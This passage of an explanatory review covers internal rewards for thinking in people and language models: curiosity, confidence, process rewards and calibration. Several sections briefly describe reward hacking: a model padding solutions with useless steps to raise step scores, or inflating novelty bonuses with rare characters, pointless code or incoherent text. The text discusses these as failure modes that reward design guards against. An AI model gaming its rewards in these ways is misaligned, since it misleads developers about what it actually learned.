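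The researchers could not control which anagrams produced an aha, which weakens these comparisons. A claim that already seemed plausible may have made its missing word easier to find. A further experiment randomly assigned people to solve the anagram either within the claim or ten seconds before seeing it. Ratings averaged 6.94 when people solved it within the claim and 5.98 when they solved it beforehand. The lower figure was about the same as when people rated the claims before solving anything. Solving the anagram beforehand both added a delay and separated the anagram from the claim, so it isn't clear which change removed the effect.

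### Learning which thoughts to have

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues study a slower process, in which people learn, over many problems, which mental steps are worth taking. They call it metacognitive reinforcement learning. The state is what a person currently believes, and the actions are taking another step of thinking or stopping. Each step carries a penalty, and stopping brings the reward from the resulting plan.

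*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) made people's planning visible as clicks on a screen. Volunteers guided a spider through a maze and gave up points to reveal its hidden rewards, one click at a time. Over 35 rounds, they learned to click more when the rewards varied widely and less when they varied little. With small rewards, they averaged 2.59 clicks per round when each click deducted one point and 0.64 when it deducted five.

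The final score of each round says little about which clicks were useful. He, Jain and Lieder therefore proposed that the brain rewards each planning step with a pseudo-reward:

*PR* = (value of the new plan) − (value of the old plan)

with both plans valued using what the person knows after the click. This differs from a rise in expected success. Suppose someone values the left path at 10 points and the right path at 8, and so plans to go left.

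| What a click reveals | Left path | Right path | Change in expected score | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left path is better than expected | 30 | 8 | +20 | 0 |
| The left path is worse than expected | −5 | 8 | −2 | +13 |
| The right path is better than expected | 10 | 25 | +15 | +15 |

Good news about the left path raises the person's expectations but doesn't change their plan, so it earns no pseudo-reward. Bad news lowers their expectations but earns a pseudo-reward of 13 because it leads them to avoid a bad choice. A learner rewarded this way gains nothing from being optimistic about its current plan, but it could still be rewarded for a bad switch if it overrates a new plan.

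Not everyone seems to learn like this. He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, fitted 86 models to the clicks of 382 people. Among the 224 who showed signs of learning, models with pseudo-rewards best described about 42%. The share was about 30% in He and Lieder (2025), *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, which used a task that required an unfamiliar strategy. These people scored higher than the rest, but they also planned more, so the pseudo-rewards may not be the reason.

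*Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, by He and Lieder, describes the experiment that produced the data. Among its 349 participants, use of the best strategy rose from 0.79% in the first round to 28.57% after 120 rounds. The fitted models discovered this strategy more slowly than people did, even with pseudo-rewards added, so the theory does not yet fully explain how people discover new ways to think.

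Srinivas, He and Lieder (2023), in *Learning planning strategies without feedback*, tested how people learn when they see only some of their scores. One group played 30 rounds of the spider game and saw every score, while the other played 120 rounds and saw only 30 scores. The two groups reached similar levels of performance. Early in the game, people improved as much from rounds without a score as from rounds with one, but later they learned only from rounds with a score.

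For 83% of the group with scarce feedback, the best models included self-evaluation, which treats the amount a person expects the plan to earn as the reward for a round without a score. No outcome followed to cancel this reward, and it apparently worked. But the estimate was easy to get right, since the clicks had revealed true values and the person only had to add them up. Srinivas and colleagues expect outside feedback to matter more where plans are harder to judge.

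### Byrnes's theory of thought selection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies a similar idea to thoughts in general. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, he proposes that the cortex keeps generating candidate thoughts while other circuits, including parts of the striatum, learn to predict how good each one will be. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose basic wiring is innate, combine these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger. If the resulting value is high, the thought stays in mind and may lead to action. Otherwise, the brain drops it and tries another. For example, someone on a sofa might think of going for a run and lose interest, then think of running with a friend and get up.

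In this theory, when the innate circuits receive no evidence of their own, they pass on the learned prediction unchanged. A hopeful thought then keeps its value until an outcome corrects it, as with the missing last bracket in the student's sum.

Byrnes based the theory on anatomy and the logic of reinforcement learning, and it is much broader than the experiments that support it. One objection is that people dwell on worries they would rather drop. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which can keep an unpleasant thought in mind much as it keeps an itch in mind. That is plausible, but such exceptions make the theory harder to test.

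Habit is another problem for the theory. Among the learning models in the strategy-discovery experiment, one that repeats earlier planning steps regardless of their value best described 39% of people. The theory also has to explain why people look for bad news, as when a click reveals that the path on the left is a mistake. A defender could answer that people are attracted to the thought that follows, of switching to the path on the right.

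### Value functions and step-by-step rewards in models

Language models can also learn from expected success. In PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified, a second network, called a value function, reads an unfinished chain of thought and predicts the final reward. Engineers train it to reduce (*V* − *R*)², the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. Changes in the prediction from one token to the next help determine which tokens to reinforce. Methods that pair a policy with a value function are called actor-critic methods. Srinivas and colleagues suggest them as a machine counterpart to human self-evaluation, which they consider more sophisticated.

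A verifier keeps the value function tied to outcomes. Suppose a model writes "this clearly works", and the predicted chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for no good reason. If the answer is wrong, the final error is −0.7 instead of −0.5, which cancels the 0.2 reward for the phrase. Training on the result also lowers the prediction for similar text. Without a verifier, the phrase would keep its reward, and the model would learn to write it more often.

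Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often measure something different. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human ratings of whether steps were correct. They used it to choose among finished solutions, which is safer than training another model to maximise the scores. If a model were rewarded with the sum of its step scores, ten steps scoring 0.9 each would total 9 and three would total 2.7, so it would learn to pad its solutions with correct but useless steps, much as the cyclist learned to ride in loops.

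Rewarding the change in expected success removes that incentive. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues reward each step by how much it changes a separate model's estimated chance of reaching the right answer. If two of that model's eight continuations succeed from just before the step and six of eight succeed from just after it, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. A step that only restates the problem gets about zero because it barely changes the chance of success.

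These estimates depend on outcomes because an answer key checks every continuation. Running so many continuations takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a network to predict the success rates. That network can become unreliable as the model starts writing steps unlike those in the network's training data. Developers can reduce this problem by retraining the network on fresh continuations and by keeping the verifier's reward for the final answer.

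## Curiosity as a reward for thinking

A learner rewarded only for expected success tends to stay with thoughts that already look promising. A curiosity reward is an internal reward that instead favours the unfamiliar. The learner receives it for encountering something it doesn't know or for learning it, and researchers have based it on novelty, surprise or learning progress.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

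A novelty reward depends on how often the learner has met a situation before. A common choice is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of encounters, so the reward is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. A surprise reward depends on how wrong the learner's prediction was. A reward for learning progress depends on how much the predictions have improved:

*L* = *e*₁ − *e*₂

where *e*₁ is the learner's earlier error rate and *e*₂ its current one. In the invented example below, someone has practised three activities for a while.

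| Activity | Earlier error rate | Current error rate | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding single digits | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Playing a new card game | 40% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Guessing coin flips | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The surprise reward is highest for the coin flips, even though there is nothing to learn from them. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a robot rewarded for surprise could watch static on a television forever. A novelty reward based on exact counts has the same weakness, since no two screens of static are identical.

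Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace the remedy to their co-author, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He first rewarded learners for prediction errors and later for reducing them. He also expressed the idea in terms of compression. A learner that discovers that a list of numbers consists of the squares can store the rule instead of the list. Its reward is proportional to how quickly its record of past observations shrinks. Static has no rule to discover, so the record of it doesn't shrink.

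Learning progress is harder to measure than surprise. If the person in the example guessed ten coin flips and then ten more, their error rate would typically change by almost 20 percentage points by chance alone, and a drop of that size could look like progress.

### Dopamine and advance information

Animals will work for information they can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One target led to a symbol that revealed whether the monkey would get a large or small drink of water, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and both sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time and the other almost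 always.

The information might have helped the monkeys prepare to drink, so in a second version every trial ended with an informative symbol, and the monkeys chose only whether to get the information immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to get it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

The researchers recorded 47 neurons that they presumed, from their electrical properties, to release dopamine. These neurons responded to signs of a large or small drink, as expected if they signal reward prediction error. They also tended to fire more for the target that led to information than for the one that didn't. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when the preference was stronger (a correlation of 0.44).

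The usual prediction error does not explain the preference. If a large drink is worth 1 and a small one 0, the monkey expects 0.5. The informative symbol then produces an error of +0.5 or −0.5. These errors average zero, and a meaningless symbol also produces an error of zero. Perhaps good news excites the monkey more than bad news disappoints it. If the errors counted as +0.5 and −0.3, information would be worth +0.1 on average. Another possibility is that uncertainty is unpleasant. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka could not tell which explanation was right.

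Later work supports parts of both. *The value of what's to come* (2020) analysed people's brain scans using a model in which looking forward to a reward is itself enjoyable. During the wait, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain, tracked this enjoyment. When advance information arrived, the dopamine-producing midbrain signalled the combined change in expected enjoyment and reward. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to surprise and was linked with both regions. In this model, people seek information partly because good news makes waiting pleasant. But *To know or not to know*, a 2024 review, reports that monkeys and people value information more when they are more uncertain, which suggests that resolving uncertainty matters too.

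### Curiosity and memory

Researchers often use trivia questions to study curiosity in people. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu and colleagues scanned 19 students as they read 40 questions, silently guessed each answer, and rated their curiosity and confidence. The left caudate, part of the striatum, was more active when the students were more curious. In a separate experiment, students gave up tokens or waiting time to learn the answers they were most curious about.

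Curiosity also predicted memory. Of 16 other students who did the task outside the scanner, 12 returned 11 to 16 days later. For questions they had first guessed wrong, they remembered more of the correct answers they had been curious about. This held after the researchers accounted for the students' confidence.

Whatever makes a question interesting could also make its answer easier to remember. Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, addressed this by showing volunteers a face unrelated to the question during the 14-second wait for the answer. In a surprise test later that day, people recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been curious about and 54.1% of the others. They also recognised the faces slightly better if they had been waiting for an interesting answer (42.4% compared with 38.2%, after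 subtracting false alarms), which suggests that a state of curiosity helps memory more generally.

In a second group tested a day later, the gap for answers was just as large (45.9% and 28.1%). The advantage for faces appeared only when people recognised them confidently.

Activity in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens rose with curiosity when the question appeared, but not when the answer did. This activity therefore looks more like anticipation of a reward than a response to receiving one. Gruber and colleagues could not measure how satisfying each answer was, so they may have missed a response to the answers. Their scans did not measure dopamine directly. Neither trivia study tested whether satisfied curiosity makes people more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it.

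The effect of outside rewards on people's memory depends on their curiosity. In an experiment by Murayama and Kuhbandner that Gruber and colleagues cite, rewards improved memory for answers to boring questions, but not for answers people were curious about.

### Do people follow their learning progress?

Trivia questions take seconds, whereas learning progress matters most over longer practice. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game in which they guessed what monsters liked to eat. In three of the four monster families, the monsters' features determined their tastes, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, players made 250 more guesses, choosing a family each time. Half the players knew that a test would follow,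 and the rest could play however they liked.

| Rule for the family | Share of guesses, expecting a test | Share of guesses, no test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, with a distracting second one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| None (random) | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The group expecting a test spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn, as we would expect if surprise were rewarding. But the test also gave them good reason to keep working on whatever they were failing. Even so, the models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress as well as the current success rate. People seem to notice their progress, but it is only one influence on what they do.

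Other experiments have had similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making progress. When they moved on, both expected progress and novelty influenced which activity they chose next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game. The children who were more interested in progress also learned better.

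### Curiosity and confidence can pull in opposite directions

A confidence reward is higher when a learner is more certain, while novelty and surprise rewards are higher when its situation is less familiar. Suppose a language model writes two correct answers to the same question, giving each token a probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.74 in the second. One confidence reward is the average log-probability per token, which is −0.05 for the first answer and −0.30 for the second. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, so training encourages the first answer and discourages the second. A simple curiosity reward is the negative of this average, 0.05 and 0.30, which reverses the advantages and therefore the effect of training on each answer.

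Human curiosity matches neither reward. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people were most curious when they were about 50% confident. The fitted curve was

*Q* = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*)

where *P* is confidence and *Q* is curiosity, in standard deviations above or below the person's average. It gives −0.49 for someone with no idea of the answer, +0.51 at 50% confidence and −0.88 for someone who is certain. The model's confidence reward keeps rising as its tokens become more likely, and its curiosity reward keeps rising as they become less likely. The second would be highest for gibberish.

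Some methods reward both certainty and uncertainty. Yang and colleagues describe DACE, which penalises certainty on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones. Rewards for learning progress also involve both, because a learner earns them by moving from uncertainty to knowledge, provided its predictions improve.

### Perplexity and disagreement

In September 2025, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, added curiosity to RLVR. They were trying to prevent models from settling too early on a few familiar ways of solving problems. Their first bonus is based on perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The bonus *B* is the negative average log-probability from the example above, and the total reward is

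*R* = *r* + *w* × min(|*r*|/3, *B*)

where *r* is the verifier's reward, +1 or −1, and *w* is a weight that falls during training. The bonus can never exceed a third of the verifier's reward, so a wrong answer cannot overtake a right one by being strange. The table applies the formula to four answers to one question, with *w* = 1.

| Answer | Verifier's reward | Bonus | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
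| Right and familiar | +1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | +0.87 |
| Right and unfamiliar | +1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | +1.12 |
| Wrong and familiar | −1 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −1.12 |
| Wrong and unfamiliar | −1 | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.87 |

Without the bonus, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. With it, training favours unfamiliar right answers and discourages confident mistakes most. Dai and colleagues prove this ordering for an idealised update.

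The cap works less well when the verifier gives every answer the same verdict. If all four answers are wrong, and two get a curiosity bonus of 0.05 while two get 0.30, GRPO divides by the small spread between the bonuses and assigns advantages of −1 and +1. The model then learns at full strength to write the less familiar wrong answers. This might help it stop repeating a mistake, but only the curiosity bonus is guiding the update.

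The second bonus works with PPO. Dai and colleagues replaced the single value function with several that share most of one network, and rewarded the model for continuing in directions where the value functions' predictions disagreed. Disagreement should be greatest where the model has little experience. As expected, it fell during training and was higher on unfamiliar test questions than on training questions.

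The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, this disagreement approaches a novelty reward based on counts. The proof assumes that each value function learns from a different random part of the data. In the main comparison, all the value functions in the four-function version learned from the same data, so the theorem does not explain that version's gain.

### Losing the link between confidence and correctness

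Dai and colleagues also tracked perplexity during ordinary GRPO training. At first, the model's right answers had lower perplexity than its wrong ones, so its confidence was some guide to whether an answer was correct. The gap shrank and then disappeared, which they call calibration collapse. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training.

The model lost discrimination, as defined earlier, but the result does not show how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Perplexity also measures certainty about the wording of a whole response, not about its final answer. Still, the finding means that a verifier alone does not preserve a useful sense of confidence. The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion weights. Dai and colleagues hypothesize that the loss occurred because rewarding final answers neglects the reasoning before them.

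### Counting with coin flips

Counting is a more direct way to measure novelty, but a long chain of thought almost never appears twice. Dai and colleagues tried grouping similar responses and counting the groups, but most responses fell into the same few groups. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) introduced MERCI, which estimates the counts with a second network.

Each time the model reaches a point in a text, the method flips 20 imaginary coins, scored +1 or −1, and trains the second network to predict the results. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for each coin is its average over all visits to that point. After one visit, that average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After *n* visits, the heads and tails partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/*n*. The squared output therefore estimates how rare the point is. Because the network gives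 similar outputs for similar texts, it can also estimate the rarity of text it has never seen.

MERCI combines these estimates across a response and gives a bonus only to responses more novel than the average for their question. It ignores isolated unusual tokens and, in mathematics, passages of Python code, because the model could otherwise earn the bonus with rare characters or pointless code. Yang and colleagues raise a similar concern that a model could inflate CDE's novelty score by writing incoherent text.

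The bonus can change an answer's advantage by at most a fixed fraction of the advantage computed from the verifier's reward. When all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, that advantage is zero, and so is the bonus. MERCI therefore avoids the problem CDE has with such questions, but it also doesn't help on questions the model always fails.

Both methods brought modest gains. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

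| Training | Curiosity bonus | Model | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Perplexity (CDE) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Four mathematics sets | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| PPO | Disagreement of four value functions (CDE) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Four mathematics sets | 46.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | Counts (MERCI) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics sets | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| GRPO | Counts (MERCI) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries, familiar type | 60.7 | 63.0 |
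| GRPO | Counts (MERCI) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries, new type | 74.7 | 78.0 |

The perplexity bonus helped only when it was gradually reduced during training. When it stayed at full strength, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Dai and colleagues did not test a random bonus of the same size, so part of the gain could come from added variety of any kind. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has compared the curiosity methods on a shared benchmark.

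Both CDE and MERCI add a small curiosity reward to a verifier's reward. Their results show that curiosity can help a model find answers that pass the verifier, but don't establish whether a model could learn to reason from curiosity alone.

### Is varied sampling curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that methods like CDE should not be called curiosity. A language model in use is a fixed rule for turning text into next-token probabilities. Making its choices more random or searching through many possible answers changes what it writes, but not the rule. In their view, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions during its current task, choose actions it is likely to learn from, and keep what it learns. An agent with open-ended curiosity must also decide for itself what to investigate.

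A curious agent studying a new material would keep several rival hypotheses and run the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It would then use the result to choose the next experiment, rather than running a varied set in any order.

The criticism fits CDE's perplexity bonus well. Perplexity measures how unusual a response is to the model that wrote it, which doesn't indicate what the verifier will do. MERCI's results also suggest that such bonuses mostly preserve variety. The untrained Llama model solved 94.6% of the database queries of the new type when given 16 attempts at each. GRPO cut this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it only to 85.6%. The model trained with GRPO and MERCI did beat the untrained one on the 2025 AIME, solving 60.0% of the problems compared with 53.3% when given 256 attempts at each, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

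The criticism fits CDE's other bonus poorly, and Amayuelas and colleagues discuss only perplexity. The value functions learn to predict the verifier's reward, which is the environment's response, and they keep what they learn. Training steers the model to where they disagree, much as the curious agent picks the experiment on which its hypotheses differ. This method lacks improvement within a single task, which is hard to achieve in mathematics because the reward arrives only once the answer is finished.

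The definition would also exclude some of the best evidence from brains. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys wanted to know the size of their next drink, but that knowledge was useless one trial later, so the monkeys would not count as curious if curiosity requires lasting improvement. The proposed conditions describe investigating, which is narrower than wanting to know.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's predictions can improve from what it reads during a task, but they point out that the model doesn't usually choose its actions to bring about that improvement, and that it loses the improvement when the text is gone. They propose an experiment to test for curiosity. If two actions are equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and that preference should disappear when researchers switch off the internal reward.

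They also name systems that already meet the first four conditions. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about how its environment responds, acts to test them and revises them based on the results, without changing the language model's weights. Its designers tried rewarding both prediction error and learning progress, and prediction error worked better because learning progress was hard to estimate.

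## Does internal reward produce overconfidence?

When experimenters hid people's winnings, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not change significantly. A general argument predicts something similar for any learner that rewards its own confidence. It has three premises:

1. Confidence acts as a reward.
2. Rewarded answers become more likely, and the learner holds them more confidently.
3. Without outside correction, nothing lowers the learner's confidence in its errors.

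The conclusion is that confidence comes to exceed accuracy. This also requires accuracy to rise more slowly than confidence, because a learner whose accuracy kept pace would stay calibrated.

If the argument is sound, self-rewarded training should amplify the learner's early preferences. The gap between confidence and accuracy should widen the longer the learner goes without outside feedback, and occasional feedback should narrow it.

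Models do amplify their early preferences, which is what sharpening means. But it doesn't make every model overconfident, because some start out underconfident. On the earlier imaginary test of 100 questions, the model's most common answer to each question starts with a probability of 40% and is right on 60 questions. If we treat that probability as the model's confidence, three rounds of majority-vote training have the following effect.

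| Round | Confidence in the most common answer | Accuracy of that answer | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| 1 | 64% | 60% | +4 points |
| 2 | 83% | 60% | +23 points |
| 3 | 93% | 60% | +33 points |

The first round of self-rewarded training improves calibration, but later rounds worsen it. A study could therefore find either effect, depending on how confident the model was at the start and when the researchers stopped training.

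### Confidence after Intuitor and RLSF

Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong responses to MATH-500 problems. Average self-certainty rose both in models trained with Intuitor and in those trained on correct answers. In a rank-based statistical test, right responses tended to have higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and the separation was clearest after training with Intuitor.

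Discrimination can therefore improve while overall confidence rises, as with the hypothetical learner C, who was 30 points overconfident but ranked its answers well. It is unclear whether Intuitor's models were overconfident, because self-certainty is not a probability and subtracting accuracy from it would be meaningless.

Van Niekerk and colleagues measured calibration for RLSF, the method that ranks responses by the model's confidence in its final answer. They used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The average ignores the direction of each gap and gives larger groups more weight. The table shows results for the main version of RLSF, which uses PPO, and for a DPO variant, which trains directly on the ranked responses without a separate reward network.

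| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (PPO) | Calibration error before | After (PPO) | After (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
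| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |

With PPO, the error fell in four of the six cases and rose slightly in the other two. With DPO, it rose in five.

The largest improvement was on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three points on average, so most of the original error of 16.1 must have been underconfidence. RLSF apparently reduced the error by making the model more confident, as in the first round of the invented example.

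Qwen's error on GSM8K fell during training because its accuracy rose, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. The trained model was right 58.6% of the time and had an error of 41.9. A model with the same accuracy that was always completely certain would have an error of 41.4. Relative to such a model, calibration got slightly worse.

In one case, RLSF made a model less confident in a wrong answer. Asked what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject, the model chose "fatigue" instead of "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712.

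An external reward harmed calibration more than RLSF did. Van Niekerk and colleagues also trained both arithmetic models with a reward network built from human preferences, and calibration error rose by 2.5 to 8.4 points across all four comparisons. RLSF is a mild test of the argument, however, because its scorer is frozen. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that RLSF may reinforce confident errors, and that repeating it could make a model's reasoning more confident without improving it.

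### Longer training and occasional feedback

There are few direct measurements of calibration after long training on majority votes or entropy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that entropy rewards may eventually produce overconfidence. A majority-vote reward itself measures one kind of confidence, since it is higher when more of the model's answers agree. By that measure, collapse is extreme overconfidence. The collapsed model that answered 1 to every question was completely consistent, but its answers were almost always wrong.

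Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong votes cause the decline. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using true answers, majority votes, and majority votes with the wrong ones removed. The ordinary votes became less accurate during training and performance then fell sharply, but performance remained stable when the wrong votes were removed. This supports the premise that uncorrected errors persist and suggests that self-reward is much safer when the model's preferred answers are right.

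Removing every wrong vote requires knowing all the answers. To see whether a few true answers would be enough, Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which votes to correct. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random or by how the model's answers were distributed. It worked best when they chose the questions on which the true answer would change the GRPO advantages most. They measured this change as

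*D* = √(Σ(*A* − *A*′)²)

where *A* is the advantage of a response under the true answer, *A*′ its advantage under the vote, and the sum covers all the responses to the question.

In the earlier example of eight responses, the wrong answer 15 beat the right answer 12 by three votes to two. Replacing the vote with the true answer gives *D* = 4.8. If none of the eight responses were right, using the true answer would make every advantage zero, and *D* would be 2.8. Outside feedback is therefore more useful when some of the model's responses are right but are outvoted.

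Calculating *D* also requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained small networks to predict *D* from features such as response length and the spread of answers. With true answers for 20% of the problems, their method consistently beat training on votes alone and came much closer to the results of training on all the true answers. *TRUER* (2026) found that most errors in majority-vote rewards were rewards for wrong answers. It used limited outside supervision to train a network that corrects the rewards, which also improved the final models.

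A third approach mixes self-certainty with verified examples of reasoning. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, measure how much each step of a response raises the model's probability for its final answer. If this confidence barely grows, training relies more on the verified example and less on self-certainty. With few verified examples, this method averaged 54.1% accuracy on four tests, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 47.8% for learning from the examples alone. In a blind review by four experts, poorly supported conclusions were concentrated among responses with little growth in confidence, but higher growth did not consistently mean better reasoning.

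Occasional feedback can keep training from going wrong, as the argument predicts, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it had to be given on the right questions. Those experiments and *TRUER* measured accuracy rather than calibration, so we still don't know how much feedback narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### How well the comparison with brains holds

The argument may apply less well to people because their feedback usually resumes. In the hidden-payoff experiment, it resumed after at most 15 choices, although some of the extra confidence apparently remained. A language model may go through hundreds of updates without any feedback on whether its answers were right, so overconfidence is a greater concern for models than for people.

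Another objection is that a person's confidence may come partly from a separate process from the one that made the choice. People often notice their own slips immediately, so the brain can evaluate a response using a different process from the one that produced it. When self-certainty or entropy is the reward, the same next-token probabilities produce the model's answer and score it. A false belief that makes a wrong answer likely therefore also tends to raise that answer's score.

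A model asked to reassess its own answer may favour it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models possible answers to multiple-choice questions. They placed each answer either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence without retraining.

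This bias might do less harm in training than in use. If a model overrates all its responses to a question by 16 points, GRPO's group average also rises by 16 points, so the advantages stay the same. But the bias still misleads users who rely on the model's stated confidence.

The premise that nothing lowers confidence in errors is also too strong. In the experiment with faint stripes, every trial gave people new evidence, and their perception improved without feedback. In language models, training on one question sometimes corrects the answer to another. The argument applies best when a learner keeps returning to the same questions with no new evidence and is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers.

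### Why a verifier does not prevent overconfidence

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gets an average reward of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know." The reward for a guess is also the same whether the model states 20% confidence or certainty.

Such a reward can also make token probabilities less well calibrated. Suppose one of two words is right 70% of the time in some context. In next-token prediction, the model scores best by giving that word a probability of 0.7. With a right-or-wrong reward, it gets the most reward by giving the word a probability of 1. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this distinction more generally and reports that further supervised training after reinforcement learning can restore calibration.

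Several measurements fit this explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trained only on next-token prediction had calibration errors of only 4 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions. Training to follow instructions added about 13 points on average, though that training includes more than right-or-wrong rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the models it tested were already very overconfident in mathematics and that RLVR made them more so. According to *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026), RLVR lets confident wrong answers accumulate, and penalising them more heavily keeps solutions more varied without lowering accuracy on a single attempt.

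### A reward for honest confidence

A verifier can also check whether a model's confidence was justified. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which they presented at ICLR in 2026. The model gives an answer and states its confidence *q*, a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident right answer earns almost 1, and a confident wrong answer earns almost −1.

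If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 if the model states a confidence of 0.2, and 0.04 − 0.64 = −0.6 if it claims to be certain.

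Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The table shows calibration error in percentage points and discrimination on the earlier scale, where 0.50 is chance.

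| Training | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence network | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 |
| None | Six other sets | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Six other sets | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
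| The same, plus a separate confidence network | Six other sets | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | Six other sets | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error was also 37 points. On the other sets, both figures were 46. A model that always claimed to be certain would also have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The trained model's calibration was better than before training on HotpotQA, because its accuracy had risen so much, but worse on the new questions in the other sets.

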